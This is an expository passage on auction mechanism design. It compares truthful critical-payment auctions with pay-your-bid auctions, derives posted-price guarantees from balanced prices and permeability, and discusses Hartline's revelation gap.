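In a single-parameter setting, any monotone algorithm becomes truthful if winners pay their critical bids. If everyone then bids honestly, welfare is within the approximation ratio $\alpha$ of optimal, with no further loss from strategic behaviour. The algorithm doesn't have to be loser-independent, so the designer can use whichever monotone algorithm approximates best.

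For the square-root greedy algorithm with 100 items, the truthful version has a ratio of 10 and the pay-your-bid version has a bound of 10.0005, so the choice hardly matters, but it matters a great deal when a better algorithm exists and has high permeability. The fast exact algorithm for time intervals is monotone, so critical payments make it truthful with no loss of welfare. For identical units with known demands, *Algorithms as Mechanisms*, by Dütting and colleagues, cites a method by Briest and others that gives truthful mechanisms with ratios as close to 1 as the designer likes.

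| Auction | Ratio of a truthful mechanism | Limit on smoothness bounds for deterministic pay-your-bid auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles of 100 items, fast algorithm | 10 | at least 10 |
| Bundles of 100 items, unlimited computing time | 1 | at least 10 |
| Intervals in 1,000,000 time slots | 1 | at least 1,000 |
| 100 identical units, known demands | $1 + \varepsilon$ | at least 10 |

The last limit follows from the earlier argument with one large bidder and many small ones, which also applies to identical units. Randomised pay-your-bid auctions have bounds of 63 for the intervals and 16 for the units, both still far above 1.

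Defenders of pay-your-bid auctions reply that truthful auctions also have bad equilibria and that pay-your-bid rules are simple. Both replies apply even to a single auction where each bidder has one private number. Two other replies concern bidders who take part in several auctions or have more complex preferences.

### Bad equilibria of truthful auctions

Lucier and Borodin point out that truthfulness does not imply a guarantee for every equilibrium, since the truthful second-price auction also has inefficient equilibria. The earlier example relied on a bidder bidding more than its value, but bidding too little can also make an equilibrium inefficient.

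Suppose an auction sells 100 items using the exact algorithm with critical payments. One bidder wants the whole set, 100 others each want a different item, and every bidder has a value of 1 for what they want. If the whole-set bidder bids 1 and the others bid zero, the whole-set bidder wins and pays nothing. A single-item bidder acting alone would have to pay 1 to win, so it can't gain by changing its bid. This is an equilibrium in which nobody overbids, yet welfare is 1 when 100 was possible. Under the pay-your-bid rule, by contrast, every pure equilibrium of this auction is efficient.

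This shows that the two columns in the table describe different kinds of guarantee, but it is weak evidence that a truthful auction would do badly in practice. The single-item bidders bid zero, although bidding their value of 1 would never earn them less and could earn them more, so any adviser would tell them to bid their value. The evidence is stronger if bidders learn only from their own results. A single-item bidder who has bid zero for a thousand rounds against these bids has no regret, since no other bid would have earned anything.

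### Simple rules

Syrgkanis and Tardos note that online markets run millions of auctions, so they need very simple rules, and that the rules in use are typically not truthful. A winner in a pay-your-bid auction can predict the payment from its own bid, whereas a truthful auction charges the critical bid, the lowest bid that would still have won, which depends on other bids the winner may never see.

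For greedy algorithms, though, the computational advantage is small. To find a winner's critical bid, the seller can rerun the algorithm without that winner and see which accepted bid would have blocked the winner's bid. And the pay-your-bid rule is simple mainly for the seller, because bidders have to decide how far to shade their bids, which is complicated even with one item and two bidders. In a truthful auction, a bidder only has to know its own value. Smoothness makes this less of a problem, because its bounds also cover bidders who learn by trial and error.

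### Several auctions at once

Truthful auctions generally stop being truthful when they run together, as in the earlier example of a bidder who wants one item and honestly bids for two. The usual way to restore truthfulness is the *revelation principle*. If a mechanism has a good equilibrium, a designer can ask bidders for their values and play the equilibrium strategies for them, which makes honesty an equilibrium. Syrgkanis and Tardos observe that this works only for a mechanism in isolation. Across a market, competing sellers would have to hand control to a coordinator and agree on how to divide the revenue.

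This reply holds only if a bidder's value in one auction depends on what it wins in another. If values add up across simultaneous auctions, honest bidding remains optimal in each. Even when they don't, the composed bound for critical payments exceeds the pay-your-bid bound by less than 1, provided that nobody overbids.

### Richer preferences

Critical payments stop being truthful when a bidder would accept any of several bundles. Suppose a greedy auction sells items $a$ and $b$ in order of bid, and each bidder can win one item. Bidder 1 values $a$ at 10 and $b$ at 9, and bidder 2 bids 9.5 for $a$ only. If bidder 1 is honest, it wins $a$, pays 9.5 and earns 0.5. If it bids only on $b$, it gets $b$ for free and earns 9. The algorithm gives bidder 1 the item with the highest bid, but a truthful mechanism would have to give it the item with the highest profit at the current prices. (The manipulation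 also happens to raise welfare from 10 to 18.5.)

Designers can build truthful approximations for such bidders, but these often have worse ratios or need more computation. According to Lucier and Borodin, researchers have largely succeeded in finding truthful alternatives when each bidder has one private number, but for some richer problems the best truthful mechanisms have far worse ratios than ordinary algorithms. Dütting and colleagues write that general methods for making algorithms truthful need much more computation than the algorithms themselves. Some of these methods also produce mechanisms that lose their full worst-case factor on *every* input. With a factor of 8, such a mechanism would serve a bidder who had no competition only one time in eight.

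This is the best argument for accepting strategic bidding, but it is not a reason to prefer the pay-your-bid rule in a single-parameter auction. A seller who runs only one such auction and trusts bidders to follow a dominant strategy would usually do better with critical payments.

### Balanced prices

A seller could also avoid bidding. In a *posted-price mechanism*, the seller approaches buyers one at a time, quotes each a price that may depend on earlier sales, and lets the buyer accept or decline. The mechanism is truthful because a buyer's answer cannot change the price they were offered. Unlike in the auctions above, the seller must know the distributions of the buyers' values in advance to set good prices.

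A welfare guarantee for such a mechanism is a form of *prophet inequality*, which compares a seller who must decide as buyers arrive with a prophet who knows all their values in advance. Prices that are too low let an early buyer with a low value take what a later one needs, and prices that are too high prevent valuable sales. In *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy*, Dütting and colleagues define prices that avoid both problems when the values are known.

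Let $\text{OPT}(v \mid X)$ be the most welfare still available from other buyers after the buyers in $X$ have bought. The prices $p_i$ are *$(h, \ell)$-balanced* if, for every feasible set $X$ and every set $Y$ of buyers who could still buy alongside it,

$$\sum_{i \in X} p_i \ \ge\ \frac1h\big(\text{OPT}(v) - \text{OPT}(v \mid X)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i \in Y} p_i \ \le\ \ell\,\text{OPT}(v \mid X).$$

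Here $p_i$ is the price quoted on buyer $i$'s turn. (The paper writes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for $h$ and $\ell$.) The first condition makes buyers pay for a share of the welfare that their purchases rule out. The second keeps the remaining options affordable.

If values are independent, the seller can average these prices over all possible values and multiply the result by $\delta = h/(1 + h\ell)$. Expected welfare is then at least

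$$\frac{1}{1 + h\ell}\,\mathbf{E}[\text{OPT}(v)].$$

For the proof, let $X$ be the set of buyers who buy, and let $R$ be the average of $\text{OPT}(w \mid X)$ over a fresh draw of values $w$. The first condition bounds revenue. The second bounds the buyers' utilities, by the same device of imaginary values as in the proof for Bayes–Nash equilibria:

$$\mathbf{E}[\text{Rev}] \ \ge\ \frac{\delta}{h}\big(\mathbf{E}[\text{OPT}(v)] - R\big), \qquad \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_i u_i\Big] \ \ge\ (1 - \delta\ell)\,R .$$

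With the chosen $\delta$, both coefficients equal $1/(1 + h\ell)$, so $R$ cancels when the two lines are added.

For a single item, the highest value is a $(1,1)$-balanced price, so posting half the expected highest value guarantees at least half the expected optimal welfare. With two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the price is $1/3$ and welfare is 89% of the optimum. The guarantee of one half is nearly tight when the first buyer always has a value of 1 and the second has a value of 100 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. The expected optimum is then 1.99, but every price gives an expected welfare of at most 1. A truthful second-price auction would achieve the optimum here, but it requires bids from both buyers before the item is sold.

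An example with identical units shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose there are 100 units, nobody wants more than 50, and the expected optimum is 300. The seller posts a price of 2 per unit. If at least half the units sell, revenue is at least 100. If fewer sell, every buyer could have bought its full order. The optimal orders are worth 300 on average and would cost at most 200, so the buyers keep at least 100 on average. Either way, the outcome is worth at least a third of the optimum. (These prices have $h = 2$ and $\ell = 1$. The paper's theorem swaps the two numbers, which does not change the bound.) If some orders exceed half the supply, choosing between this method and selling all the units as one block guarantees a fifth of the optimum.

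### From permeability to prices

A smooth auction can supply the prices. For each possible value vector $v$, the prices come from a hypothetical auction in which the buyers bid $v$ and an exact algorithm chooses the winners. A winner's price is its bid in that auction. Any other buyer's price is its critical bid, which is the value it would displace. As buyers purchase in turn, their prices add up to the welfare displaced, so the first condition holds with $h = 1$.

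Permeability provides the second condition. If the auction for what remains after each sale has permeability at most $\gamma$, the critical bids of any set of bidders that can still buy total at most $\gamma$ times the best remaining welfare. Dütting and colleagues show that if prices also never fall as others buy, the prices are $(1, \gamma)$-balanced, which guarantees $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the optimal welfare. For matroids, where $\gamma = 1$, this is one half.

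But prices can fall during the process. In the first section's example, Red and Blue want one item each, which they value at 10 and 8, and Green wants both items, which it values at 19 together. Under the exact algorithm, Blue's critical bid starts at 9 and drops to zero once Red has bought, because Green can no longer be served. Permeability limits the prices at the end of the process, but Blue may have been offered the earlier, higher price.

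A second construction allows for this by using greedy by bid. Each buyer who is not already in the greedy set pays the highest value it would displace, which may be much less than the total value displaced. Permeability limits the shortfall. Suppose all other purchases are fixed and a buyer bidding just over $t$ displaces a set $Z$. Each member of $Z$ would need to bid at least $t$ to get back in, while the accepted bids total about $t$. So $|Z|\,t \le \gamma t$, and the buyer displaces at most $\gamma$ others. Its price is at least $1/\gamma$ of the total value it displaces, which gives $h = \gamma$. A separate argument slices the values into layers and uses permeability again to show that prices are low enough, with $\ell = \gamma$.

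The prices satisfy only a weaker form of the second condition, with $\text{OPT}(v)$ on the right-hand side, and the guarantee becomes $1/(4h\ell) = 1/(4\gamma^2)$. The corresponding construction for the exact algorithm has $h = 1$ and $\ell = \gamma^2$, which gives the same guarantee. So if we can use smoothness to prove a price of anarchy of order $\gamma$ for either kind of auction, some posted-price mechanism loses at most a factor of order $\gamma^2$.

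This is often a poor bound. For single-minded buyers and 100 items, greedy by bid has a permeability of 100, so the bound of $4\gamma^2$ is 40,000. Selling everything as one block at half the expected highest value guarantees a factor of 200, since the optimum is at most 100 times the highest value. When no bundle has more than $d$ items, the general construction gives $4d^2$, but Dütting and colleagues find prices for individual items that guarantee $4d - 2$. For $d = 3$, this reduces the factor from 36 to 10.

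Posted prices avoid the square when, in the smoothness proof, each bidder aims for one target outcome, chosen from the values alone, at the lowest price that secures it. For an exact pay-your-bid auction whose critical prices never fall, posted prices then lose at most a factor of $(1 + \mu)/\lambda$. This factor is at most twice the price of anarchy bound, and the guarantee also covers buyers with richer preferences. The smoothness proof must still hold after some sales have taken place and with extra copies of each bidder.

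### A smooth mechanism that prices cannot match

Smoothness alone does not guarantee good posted prices. The counterexample of Dütting and colleagues resembles a club whose $n$ members must share one menu of $n$ courses, with $k$ possible dishes for each course. Member $i$ cares only about course $i$ and has one favourite dish for it, equally likely to be any of the $k$. The menu is worth 1 to the member if it includes that dish and nothing otherwise.

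A mechanism can ask every member for their favourite, serve exactly those favourites and charge nothing. Each member gets their full value by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, so nobody has a reason to lie. These values sum to the optimum, so the mechanism is $(1, 0)$-smooth and its price of anarchy is 1.

With posted prices, the first member to buy chooses the whole menu without knowing what the others like. Each of the others is then satisfied with probability $1/k$, so expected welfare is at most $1 + (n-1)/k$. With 100 members and 100 possible dishes per course, that is 1.99 instead of 100. Setting $k = n$ makes the loss grow in proportion to $n$.

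The successful mechanism is truthful, so the loss comes from selling before everyone has reported. The example also depends on a member's private information being a favourite dish and not just a value for winning, so it doesn't contradict the $\gamma^2$ result for single-parameter problems.

### The revelation gap

The revelation principle can fail even for a single mechanism if the designer does not know the distribution of values. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the designer could submit half of each bidder's reported value as their bid. Equilibrium bids are different for other distributions, and the designer cannot compute them without knowing the distribution, but bidders who know it can adjust their bids themselves.

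Hartline reviews a measure of what is lost by insisting on truthfulness in this situation. For a class of mechanisms, let $\rho$ be the best fraction of the optimum that one fixed mechanism can guarantee across all the distributions considered. The optimum here is what a designer who knew the distribution could achieve under the same constraints. The *revelation gap* is

$$1 - \frac{\rho_{\text{truthful}}}{\rho_{\text{all}}},$$

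the share of the best robust guarantee that is lost by considering only truthful mechanisms. It is 0 if truthfulness costs nothing and 1 if only non-truthful mechanisms can guarantee anything.

The welfare gap is zero in the ordinary auctions considered so far, because the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism maximises welfare for every set of values. That comparison assumes honest bidding and unlimited computing time, so it does not show which approximation algorithm to use when exact optimisation is too slow.

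When one seller trades with one buyer and the mechanism may not run a deficit, no truthful mechanism guarantees any positive fraction of the optimal gains from trade, but a non-truthful one guarantees half. It flips a coin to choose which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and it is not truthful because the best offer depends on the distribution. To see why truthful mechanisms fail, suppose one did guarantee a positive fraction, and its lowest probability of trade, over all cases where trade is worthwhile, was 20%, reached when the seller's cost is 4 and the buyer's value is 10. By reporting a value just above 4, the buyer could still trade at least 20% of the time at a price close to 4, so the buyer must earn at least $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$ from reporting truthfully. By the same argument, the seller must also earn at least 1.2. Together they would need at least 2.4, but trade creates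 only 1.2 on average in this case.

Hartline reviews two other problems with smaller gaps. In one, bidders have the same publicly known budget and independent values from the same suitable distribution. An all-pay auction then achieves the optimum even if the designer doesn't know that distribution. The best truthful guarantee is somewhere between 37% and 99% of the optimum, so the gap is between 1 and 63 percentage points.

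In the other problem, a seller wants to maximize revenue from a single buyer but has seen only one sample from the buyer's value distribution. For a standard class of distributions with thin tails, the best truthful mechanism guarantees about 65% of the optimal revenue. A non-truthful mechanism guarantees 77% by asking the buyer to commit, before seeing the sample, to paying 0.824 times the sampled value. The buyer accepts if their own value is at least 0.824 times the distribution's average, so the decision uses the buyer's knowledge of the distribution, which the seller lacks. The revelation gap is between 0.16 and 0.31.

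These comparisons depend on which non-truthful mechanisms are allowed. If several bidders know the distribution, a mechanism could ask them for it and check their answers against one another. In some settings this achieves the full optimum. Hartline regards such results as a problem with the model, because they make the guarantee trivial without giving a mechanism anyone would want to run.
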